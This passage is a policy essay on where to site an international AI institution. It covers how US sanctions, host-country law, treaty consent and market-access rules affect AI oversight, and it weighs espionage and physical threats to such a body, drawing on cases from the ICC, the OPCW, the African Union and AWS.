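By October 2026 the US had sanctioned 17 people and organizations under the order, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on a compliance blog. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials* (2026) reports that the US added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer that August. The sanctions affect private life as well as work. Judges have lost credit cards and Google accounts, according to The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026).

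The closest parallel to AI regulation is the case of Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories. She wrote to large American companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and Palantir, about their business connected with Israel. At least two of the companies she wrote to asked the White House for help, according to Reuters' *In Trump’s war on global justice*. In July 2025, the US sanctioned her for "writing threatening letters" to companies and for urging the ICC to investigate, even though the UN insisted that she had diplomatic immunity.

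An AI inspectorate would routinely write to some of the companies Albanese wrote to, requesting test results or asking about an undeclared training run. Its inspectors would be harder to portray as hostile than she was, because a treaty would authorize their requests and her letters concerned an armed conflict. But immunity would not stop the US from freezing an inspector's assets or cutting off banking services. Technical staff would have extra reason to worry, because a machine learning engineer who lost American cloud accounts and the right to enter the US would find it hard to work in the field afterward. The US might need to sanction only one or two inspectors to make the rest cautious.

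### An AI body that uses American technology

The ICC could do much of its work with other email and word-processing software. An AI testing body could not replace frontier models, because those are what it has to examine. If it accesses them through a developer's online interface, the developer can close the account within minutes. The developer might do this because a government ordered it to, because it feared sanctions, or because it disliked the last test results. A cloud provider can withdraw rented computing almost as easily.

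Chips that the body owns would keep working after sanctions began, but it could lose access to repairs, security updates and software support. It would also have trouble buying replacements, even before export controls applied. A testing laboratory could perhaps continue for a year or two on old equipment, but a joint development project would fall behind its competitors much sooner.

Exemptions like those for the ICC might not help an AI body much. According to OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), the license for technology concerns "Telecommunications and Enterprise Software". A similar license would probably keep an AI body's email and accounting running. The Treasury's definitions would determine whether it also covered AI chips, large-scale cloud computing or access to an unreleased model.

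The threat is smaller for a body that the US has joined. The US sanctioned a court that it had always refused to join and that claimed jurisdiction over Americans without US consent. It would have less reason to sanction an AI body in which it had a vote, and American companies would have more reason to cooperate with that body. The risk is greatest for a body that excludes the US but tries to inspect American companies. China could use the same methods against a body that depended on Chinese suppliers.

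### Remedies and their limits

Using several suppliers helps if they are under different governments, since three American cloud companies would all have to obey the same order. ProcoliX's withdrawal shows that even a supplier with a local address may depend on American software, customers or banks, so the body would have to check these links before signing a contract. It could divide its work between American and Chinese equipment so that neither government could stop all of it, but American developers would probably refuse to put their model weights on Chinese machines. Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn in this way because anyone may download and keep them. They are useful for research on safety methods, but testing them does not replace testing a company's newest closed model.

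Governments can also try to stop companies from obeying foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the American sanctions on its list. The EU added the sanctions on Iran to that list in 2018, but many large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued their American business more. A host could instead promise to compensate suppliers for their losses. This might have been enough to keep a firm the size of ProcoliX, but compensating a global bank or chipmaker would be far too expensive.

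If the body owns its equipment, nobody can disconnect it remotely through a cloud account. But the body would need spare parts, engineers who can maintain the system without the manufacturer, and copies of the software it depends on. Agreements with developers could let it keep a model's weights until a test is complete, even if a state imposes sanctions during the test. The body would still need a new agreement for each new model, and it would have to protect the stored weights from theft.

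A reserve fund gives an institution time to find other contributors. Switzerland has pledged 269 million francs to support Geneva's institutions, and a local fund has another 50 million. Together they equal about a tenth of what the US contributed in 2023. Martine Brunschwig Graf, who heads the local fund, told Swissinfo that it was not meant to replace lost American subsidies. An AI body is smaller and could more plausibly save a year's budget, but it should keep the money out of American banks, where sanctions could freeze it. It could also cap each member's share. The UN's cap is 22% of the regular budget, and only the US pays that much. A lower cap would reduce the damage from any single withdrawal but increase what smaller members pay.

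A second meeting place is the easiest remedy when a host refuses a delegate's visa. The founding treaty could let members move a session by majority vote whenever the host keeps out an invited delegate. The UN's AI Dialogue already alternates between New York and Geneva, so it has staff and halls in both. But a laboratory or data center cannot move for a few days, and meeting in Geneva would not protect the institution from sanctions, since organizations there use American suppliers too.

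Three sanctioned ICC judges have asked American courts to overturn the sanctions on them and the order itself, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Human Rights Watch and other groups filed a separate case in August 2026. In an earlier case in Maine, a federal judge found in July 2025 that the order probably violated the free speech rights of two American human rights advocates who worked with the ICC. But the ruling stopped the government only from enforcing the order against those two, and it did not restore services to sanctioned people.

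The best protection for an AI body is probably to make the main supplier states parties to its treaty. They could promise not to sanction its staff for official acts, to license the technology it needs, and to give long notice before ending any supply. The US could still leave the treaty or break such a promise, as the UN considered it had done when it refused Arafat a visa. It left the World Health Organization in January 2026 after giving a year's notice. A year would be enough to finish tests and move some work elsewhere. ProcoliX's other clients could not count on that much time if the US targeted them. In return, the US would expect a say in what the body inspects.

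## Does location decide which AI companies can be regulated?

Location raises two legal questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether an institution gains authority over AI companies by being based in a country. The other is whether that country's legislature can regulate the institution itself, which matters most if the institution builds AI.

A headquarters agreement gives an institution no power over companies. The UN has been in Manhattan for more than seventy years without gaining the right to inspect New York companies. Authority over companies has to come from a legislature that controls the territory where the companies operate, from states that consent to inspection by treaty, or from governments that set rules for selling in their markets.

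### Power over a territory

A state's authority over companies on its own soil is the strongest of these, because police and courts back it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts similar duties on developers of the same size but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

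An international institution would not gain any of this authority by moving to San Francisco. California officials receive the reports, and the state's attorney general sues for the penalties. The legislature would have to amend the law to give the institution any authority, and it could do that just as easily for an institution in Nairobi. SB 53 already gives international standards a small role, wherever the body that writes them is based, because a large developer's framework must explain how it incorporates them.

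Powers that depend on one government can also disappear quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs to the federal government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. An institution that relied only on its host's law would face the same risk at every election.

### Consent by treaty

The IAEA is based in Vienna, but its right to inspect nuclear sites around the world comes from a separate agreement with each state, not from Austria. The agency's statute authorizes it to apply safeguards, the checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, but does not oblige its members to accept them (IAEA, 2021).

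These agreements differ in what they open to inspection. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognizes, which include the US and China, make voluntary offers instead. Each draws up a list of facilities, and the agency chooses from that list. If the US and China claimed similar treatment in an AI treaty, then wherever the institution was based, they would decide which of their own data centers inspectors could see, while states with hardly any frontier AI opened everything.

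Weak agreements are also slow to improve. After inspectors found undeclared nuclear activities in two states in the early 1990s, the IAEA's board approved a model protocol in 1997 that gives the agency more information and wider access. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 still had only the agreement.

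Iran shows how little an inspectorate can do when a state stops cooperating. Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favor, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025) reports that under the new law, the Supreme National Security Council must approve every inspection.

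By late November 2026 the inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, which it should normally verify every month. It also does not know the exact location of a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

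Iran has not renounced its obligations. It says it will resume them when conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). It has also demanded that the IAEA keep information about its program confidential. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) quotes the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, calling access "Iran's legal obligation." The agency's board can censure Iran and refer it to the Security Council, but its inspectors cannot force their way in. Iran is an extreme case, since two states had bombed the sites, and a government could shut out AI inspectors over a much smaller matter, such as suspecting them of leaking a company's secrets.

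Remote monitoring cannot yet make up for lost access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty technical methods for checking or limiting the use of AI chips. Software can recognize AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center, but power consumption alone does not show whether the center is training AI or, say, running climate simulations. Chips that securely count their own computations would help most with a treaty, but they are among the least developed methods. They would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Until then, an AI inspectorate will depend on the consent of the states it inspects.

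### Rules attached to market access

The EU regulates AI companies even if they have no office in Europe. The EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is (*Article 2*). It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is used in the EU. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, according to the European Commission. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, so its provider must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine such a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

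The EU can regulate AI companies based elsewhere because they want access to its roughly 450 million customers. A company can avoid the rules by giving up those customers, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. The EU AI Act also exempts models used only for scientific research, as well as most research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. An American developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it only internally without coming under the Act. SB 53 would still apply to that developer if it were in California, so in this respect a law based on location reaches further than one based on market access.

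An international institution has no market of its own, but its members could agree to ban the sale of any frontier model it had not tested. Developers would then have to deal with the institution wherever it was based. Members could restrict access to chips in the same way, under something like the Secure Chips Agreement. Belfield observes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only a few governments would therefore have to enforce the agreement, and its certificate would have the same effect whether the institution was based in Vienna or Washington.

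### When the seat helps

Location can add to an institution's authority if the host country has large AI developers and is willing to legislate. Congress could require American developers to admit an institution's testers, and allow the institution to ask a federal court for an order against any that refused. It could grant the same powers to an institution in Geneva, but would probably be more willing to do so for one in the United States. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to give them access. Staff of an international institution could perhaps serve as those experts, and the institution would not have to be in the EU.

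An international AI institution would need courts to enforce its orders, and a treaty can require the courts of every member state to do so, not just the host's. The World Bank's arbitration center for investment disputes, known as ICSID, is in Washington, but every member state must enforce the sums it awards as if its own courts had ordered them. An AI treaty could do the same for fines. Stopping a training run would be harder, because ICSID's rule covers only money and national courts might hesitate to enforce a foreign order that closed a data center.

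Being near the laboratories also brings informal access. Testers who meet a company's engineers regularly may hear about a problem before it appears in any report. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, as Ansari notes, and no statute compels the developers to take part. The institute works in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and in 2024 the British government announced a second office in San Francisco, close to the main American developers. But a branch office provides informal access just as well as a headquarters does, and the company can end that access whenever it likes.

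A poorly chosen seat can reduce an institution's access to AI developers. American developers would be reluctant to open their laboratories to a body in Shanghai, and the US government might forbid it. A body in Washington would have the same problem with Chinese developers. The best seat for an inspectorate is therefore one where neither government has an excuse to refuse access.

### Who can regulate the institution

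An institution that trains frontier models could cause the same accidents as a company training them. Its legal form largely determines whether anyone outside it can impose safety rules on it, and it could take three main forms.

CERN is a treaty organization with immunity in its host states. In its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations prefers a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU creates under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with governments and companies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, tentatively favors having one or more ordinary corporations develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Investors and governments around the world would buy shares in them.

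| | Treaty organization | EU Joint Undertaking | Company under national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can pass binding safety rules** | Its member states, through its governing body; the host only as far as the treaty allows | The EU's legislators | The host's legislature and regulators; other states for products sold there |
| **Who can sue** | Staff and contractors, before internal tribunals or arbitrators; others only if it waives immunity | Staff, contractors and people it harms, largely in EU courts | Shareholders, customers, staff and people it harms, in ordinary courts |
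| **Who can shut it down** | Its members together, or a few large contributors by leaving | The Council of the EU, by repealing its founding regulation or letting it expire | The host government, by law; the shareholders, by a vote |

In a treaty organization, the same governments own the project and regulate it. They may be slow to stop a training run they have paid for, especially if they fear a rival is ahead.

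A Joint Undertaking moves control from the host state to the EU. EU law takes precedence over national law, so the host country's parliament could not rewrite the institution's rules. The EU's protocol on immunities protects its buildings and assets, but the EU's Court of Justice can authorize their seizure and hear outsiders' claims for damages. This gives an independent court oversight without giving the host's courts control, which is an advantage over the treaty model.

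The Centre for Future Generations chose the Joint Undertaking form for more practical reasons. An independent legal analysis it commissioned compared six institutions, including CERN and EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers. It found that a Joint Undertaking can take public and private money, sell products, set its own pay and admit countries outside the EU. EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed, whereas a treaty organization usually takes years to set up. However, the form does not guarantee fast hiring. EuroHPC imposed restrictive hiring rules on itself and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023.

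The blueprint has two regulatory weaknesses. It proposes the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founding members, but they would have no vote in the Council or the European Parliament, which could change the law that governs the project. The European Commission normally sits on a Joint Undertaking's governing board and also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it would be checking a project it had helped to fund and run.

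### A company under the host's law

Bostrom accepts that the host government would have the final say on safety. In his main example, where the company is in the US, the government could block a product, halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. It would give up the power to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell.

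Other governments would have weaker powers. They could buy voting shares, perhaps up to 20% per country, and regulate the company's products in their own markets. As a last resort, they could seize its data centers on their territory. Bostrom also suggests giving cryptographic keys to a group of countries, so that American data centers would keep running only while enough of those countries sent regular approval. Halting the company this way would require several countries to withhold approval.

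Bostrom adds that if the company were a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose, foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, only shareholders with a minimum stake can bring such a suit, so a government would first have to buy enough shares. People harmed by the company's products could sue under ordinary liability law.

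The case for this model rests partly on the Constitution. Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, as the dispute over the PLO's office showed, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. But the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Bostrom concedes that this protection has limits. The army seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s, in breach of a treaty, and the Supreme Court did not uphold an award of about $100 million until 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. States that joined an AI project to influence its development might also find money a poor substitute for that influence.

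Strong investor protection can also make safety regulation expensive. A law that stopped all frontier training might destroy as much of the company's value as nationalization would, and foreign shareholders would probably call it confiscation. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over its decision to close nuclear plants early. Bostrom suggests writing the host's promises to investors into treaties. Those treaties would need a clear exception for safety measures, or the host might hesitate to use the powers it keeps under the model.

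### What immunity costs

Immunity protects a project from a host that wants to take it over, but it also prevents the host's courts and regulators from intervening if the project is dangerous. In 2008, opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider sued in Hawaii because they feared it would create black holes that could destroy the Earth. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit because the American share of the project was too small for US environmental law to apply. CERN's immunity would have stopped a similar suit in France or Switzerland. The physicists had strong evidence that the collider was safe, since cosmic rays constantly cause comparable collisions in nature. Nobody has evidence that strong for the safety of future AI systems, so the lack of a court would matter more for an AI project.

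Some host law would apply on paper. The EU AI Act exempts international organizations only when they use AI under agreements with the EU or its members on law enforcement and judicial cooperation, and only if they adequately safeguard fundamental rights. This exemption fits a police organization such as Interpol but not an AI laboratory. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other paragraphs of the article containing the exemption, but not the exemption itself. A treaty organization that released a general-purpose model in the EU would therefore appear to have the same duties as a company, even if it gave the model away.

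Enforcing those duties would be difficult, because the organization could plead immunity against a fine or an inspection. European regulators could still act against importers, distributors and businesses that used its systems, since they have no immunity. If a model never left the laboratory, regulators would have no such businesses to act against, but the Act's research exemption would probably cover that model anyway.

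The most convincing answer to the problem is ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members include the US, China, Russia and the EU. ITER has the immunities of a treaty organization, but its founding agreement requires it to observe French law on nuclear safety, licensing, health and environmental protection. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let ITER go ahead with a key stage of the reactor's assembly until ITER had answered questions about radiation protection and other matters. Rival powers can evidently accept the host country's safety regulator in a joint project, at least when the regulator's subject is technical and its rules are well established.

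AI safety law is much younger than nuclear law, so adopting the host's law might add very little. A laboratory that promised to follow the AI Act would still benefit from its research exemption, and many possible hosts have no law on frontier AI at all. The treaty would also have to cover changes in the law. If the project has to follow every amendment, the host's parliament can stop the project by passing a hostile amendment. But the rules will soon be out of date if the project follows only the law as it stood at signing. A compromise would be to apply each amendment automatically unless a large majority of the members rejected it within a few months.

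A waiver of immunity for safety matters would let courts hear those cases. Leaving the decision to waive immunity to the institution's head, as the UN's convention does, gives injured people little assurance, so the treaty should contain the waiver. It could safely cover claims for death, injury and property damage. Orders to stop work are riskier, because a host could encourage a friendly litigant to bring a case and use it to halt the project or obtain its secrets. The treaty could reserve such orders for one named court or a panel of judges from several members, with the power to act within days.

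Another option is to put the regulator inside the institution. The Centre for Future Generations proposes two independent expert boards, one to keep the project to its mission and one to advise on scaling and deployment, but leaves ultimate control with the member countries. Those countries could easily ignore the boards' advice when a rival seems close behind. A safety board would be a better substitute for a domestic regulator if it could stop a training run itself, the members could not dismiss it for doing so, and only a large majority of them could overrule it.

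## Espionage, cyberattack and armed attack

Treaties and contracts can restrain a government from open acts such as refusing a visa or sanctioning a supplier. They do little to stop secret operations by a foreign intelligence service or attacks by a country at war. Against those threats, an AI institution depends on its own security, the host's intelligence service and armed forces, and to some extent its distance from potential attackers.

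### What an attacker would want

A spy at a body that convenes governments would look for negotiating instructions, unpublished drafts and private views on which governments are likely to give way. This material loses most of its value once governments agree on a text. Spies could also look for it in the capitals, where governments keep copies. A scientific panel has fewer secrets because it publishes its conclusions, unless companies have reported incidents to it in confidence.

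A verification body's secrets stay sensitive for longer. Its test reports might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, which would interest criminals as well as states. A government that planned to cheat would want the inspection schedule. A list of the world's large data centers, compiled for inspectors, would also help an attacker choose bombing targets in a war. An attacker might gain more by altering a result than by reading it, since one false report might clear a dangerous model or discredit a rival's.

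The main targets for theft at a joint development project are the model weights and the methods used to train them. A government that could not steal either might try to slow the project by damaging its equipment.

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing or blocking their transfer. The theft of a negotiating brief is harder to detect or stop because the document is small enough to fit on a phone.

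### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used security scale for model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and defines each security level (SL) by the attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

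| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication and ordinary commercial security products |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers who make a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defense |
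| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection for weights while chips are using them, four layers |
| **SL5** | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

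These definitions rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from a national security community.

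RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret. It warns that an organization will find its model weights significantly harder to secure in a country whose own services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. Such a host might put pressure on an employee's family, or get help from the telephone company and the builder. Inviolability rules prohibit much of this, but they don't help the institution detect it.

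RAND reissued the report in June 2024 with corrections and an addition to an appendix, but kept the five levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. This first draft was published in March 2026 for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes the attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state.

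Under the draft, the network that handles the most sensitive models has no outside connection. Each set of stored weights is kept in a single building, and large transfers between buildings are made on encrypted disks. Buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms, including shielding against the radio signals that computers give off. These requirements come first because they take years to meet and are hard to add to a building the institution already occupies. A host's offer of a vacant office tower is therefore of little use to a joint development project.

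Vetting staff may be harder than physically securing the site. The draft proposes five grades of vetting as the nearest private equivalent to government clearances, but it leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough. An international institution could not simply ask a government to do the vetting, because American and Chinese members would not accept each other's vetting of the staff who guard the model weights. A host that vetted everyone would also learn a lot about the people best placed to betray the institution. Close allies could recognize each other's clearances, which is a strong practical argument for a small membership.

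RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends its five-level security scale for model weights to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of these, so the main defense is to divide the knowledge among people who each need only part of it. At the upper levels, this may mean restricting travel, remote work and communication. Scientists who joined an international project to learn from each other would dislike such limits, and so would governments that joined to learn how the models work.

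A secretariat that holds no model weights could probably manage with something like SL3, though it would have to accept that capable states will read some of its correspondence. A laboratory that tests unreleased models should aim for at least SL4. A project that trains frontier models would need SL5, because it would be an obvious target for a state's top-priority operations.

### The chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague, 2018

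Among the organizations that spies are known to have targeted at their headquarters, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the most similar to an AI verification body. In April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, traveled to The Hague on diplomatic passports. They parked a rental car next to the OPCW's property, with equipment in the trunk for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on April 13, with help from the Dutch civilian intelligence service and the British, and escorted them out of the country the same day. The officers left the equipment behind.

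According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the GRU sent teams abroad to hack in person when remote hacking had failed to capture passwords or the captured accounts did not give enough access. The four officers intended to continue to Spiez, Switzerland, where a laboratory was analyzing chemical agents for the OPCW, including the one that British authorities connected to the poisoning of a former GRU officer. Russia has denied the accusations, which no court has tried.

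Location mattered here because the equipment worked only at close range, which gave the host a chance to catch the people using it. *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, says a host country has a particular responsibility to let international organizations work "both freely and safely." The OPCW (2018) likewise described the Netherlands as responsible for protecting its headquarters. Allies also shared intelligence with the Dutch. A host with a weaker intelligence service, or one that its partners did not trust, might never have learned that the car was there.

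The same investigation found that in September 2016 two of these officers broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne, Switzerland, that was hosting an anti-doping conference. They gained access to the laptop of a Canadian official staying there, and their colleagues used the stolen credentials to enter a Canadian agency's network in Canada. An AI inspector who checks test results from a hotel room would run the same risk wherever the headquarters was. As the Spiez case shows, an institution that sends samples or models to outside laboratories also relies on counterintelligence in each laboratory's host country.

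The U.S. Department of Justice says that the GRU conspirators altered some of the anti-doping files, then published medical and other private information about some 250 athletes under the name of a fake activist group. A state could likewise alter and publish a laboratory's report on a rival's AI model. If several members held signed copies of each report, such a forgery would be easier to expose.

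The public record probably makes hosts look better at stopping hostile operations than they are, because it includes the operations they stopped and omits those they missed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

### The African Union's headquarters, 2012–2020

China paid for the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. Chinese contractors built it and supplied its computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing anonymous sources at the African Union, reported that the building's servers had been sending their contents to Shanghai every night for five years. According to De Tomas Colatin's summary of the allegations in *African Union headquarters hack (2018)*, staff had noticed an unusual peak in traffic between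 midnight and 2 a.m., and technicians later removed hidden microphones from desks and walls.

China's envoy to the African Union called the spying report "preposterous and absurd," according to DW's *China calls AU spying report 'preposterous'* (2018). The head of the African Union's commission also rejected it while in Beijing with China's foreign minister beside him, saying that the organization had no secret files and nothing to spy on (Africanews, 2018).

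Nobody has published technical evidence that would settle whether the spying happened. If Le Monde's account is right, the African Union acted as though it believed the spying was real. It bought its own servers and declined China's offer to configure them, according to Privacy International's *China spies on African Union Addis Ababa headquarter*. *China bugged the African Union headquarters between 2012-2017* (2018), which translates a passage of the article, explains that the African Union also encrypted its communications and stopped sending them through Ethiopia's state telephone company. Senior officials got foreign telephone lines. They evidently distrusted Ethiopia, their host, as well as China, which had built the headquarters.

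The African Union found another breach in January 2020, after it had installed new servers. Acting on a tip from Japanese researchers, its technicians discovered that hackers had rigged servers in a basement to copy footage from security cameras across the site. Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020) names the suspects as a Chinese group nicknamed Bronze President. China also denied this. It is unclear whether the two incidents are connected, according to *African Union headquarters hack (2020)*, an entry in the case collection of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia.

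The China-Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* argues that it doesn't matter who built the headquarters, because China would have found a way into the networks anyway. The 2020 case gives that argument some support. But a builder can put microphones in the walls, which a remote hacker cannot do, and whoever installs the servers can set up access to them without having to break in. The allegations are unproven, but China did have the opportunity, and so would any government that gave an AI institution a finished building.

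An institution can accept land and money from its host and still hire its own architects, inspect the site during construction, and buy its network equipment separately. These precautions cost much less than searching a finished building for microphones. If the host objected to these conditions, the other members would have reason to doubt its intentions.

### The International Criminal Court, 2023 and 2025

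The International Criminal Court in The Hague, whose systems hold criminal evidence and the details of protected witnesses, detected an intrusion in September 2023. The evidence pointed to a targeted and sophisticated attack for espionage, according to the court's *Measures taken following the unprecedented cyber-attack on the ICC* (2023), but the court could not say who was responsible. It has not explained publicly how the attackers got in. CCDCOE's *ICC data breach (2023)* notes that it is also unclear whether they took anything, although some sources alleged a leak of highly sensitive documents.

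The International Criminal Court had a second "sophisticated and targeted" cyber security incident in late June 2025. Its statement, *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025), says that the court's alert systems discovered the incident quickly and that staff contained it. The Record's *International Criminal Court targeted by new ‘sophisticated’ attack* notes that the court did not comment on the motive or on whether the attackers had obtained sensitive information.

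The Netherlands, which had caught the GRU's car, did not prevent either intrusion. A remote attacker does not need to enter the country or get near the building, and the court would have been just as easy to reach over the internet in Nairobi or Montevideo. Dutch specialists did help the court respond in 2023, and Dutch police opened a criminal investigation.

It is unclear how much of this help the court could have demanded. The headquarters agreement obliges the Netherlands to facilitate the court's smooth functioning, but JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) finds it ambiguous whether this includes protecting the court's networks in advance. The Dutch cybersecurity center has only limited jurisdiction over independent international courts. Inviolability also makes intrusions harder to detect, because keeping the host's officials out of an institution's archives excludes people who might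 notice an intruder. An AI body's agreement should say what warnings the host must give, how quickly it must send specialists, and what those specialists may look at. The body would still be wise to employ its own security team and call on it before the host.

The host country was more useful against a human spy. The court's 2023 statement mentions an almost successful attempt to place a hostile intelligence officer inside the court as an intern. This was presumably the Russian whom Dutch intelligence exposed in June 2022. He had spent many years building a false identity as a Brazilian and had won an internship at the court, but the Dutch turned him back at the border in April 2022. An AI laboratory will hire young engineers from many countries, and it has no intelligence service of its own to check their identities.

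### Spies in the host city, and Austria's law

Hosting an institution brings more foreign officials to a city, and some of them are spies. Member states open missions to follow the institution's work, and their diplomats cannot be arrested. Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service estimated in 2023 that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russia's missions in Bern and Geneva probably worked for Russian intelligence. The historian Siegfried Beer has suggested that Vienna has at least 7,000 foreign agents, a figure that journalists often repeat but nobody can check. No reliable count allows a fair comparison between cities.

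The number of foreign intelligence officers in a host country may matter less than how its government responds to them. In March 2022 the Netherlands expelled 17 Russian intelligence officers who were accredited as diplomats, and Russia expelled 15 Dutch diplomats in return. A neutral host that values good relations with everyone may hesitate to risk such retaliation to protect another institution's secrets.

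Austria's criminal law has long reflected this attitude. Section 256 of its criminal code punishes secret intelligence work only if it is "to the detriment" of Austria. Someone who spies on the IAEA or another country's delegation in Vienna may therefore commit no offense under that section. A separate section forbids military intelligence work for a foreign state, which would cover some spying on AI but probably not the theft of a negotiating brief or a civilian test report.

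Pressure for reform grew after March 2024, when police arrested Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence official whom prosecutors suspected of passing information to Russia. Alma Zadić, then justice minister, proposed extending the law to spying on international organizations based in Austria, and the coalition that took office in March 2025 also promised tougher rules. States that consider Vienna for an AI body should make this extension a condition of their vote if parliament has not completed it. The Netherlands widened its espionage law in May 2025 to cover more digital espionage and the leaking of sensitive information that is not a state secret.

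A better espionage law would matter more for the people foreign intelligence officers recruit, such as a systems administrator or a cleaner, than for the officers themselves. Few officers would go to prison because most have diplomatic immunity, which their recruits usually lack. The law would also give police a legal basis to investigate before anything is stolen. Neither effect would extend to hackers working from abroad.

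### The strikes on Amazon's data centers, 2026

On March 1, 2026, during the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and one came down near the third, in Bahrain, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight fires caused further damage in some places. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, citing the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators.

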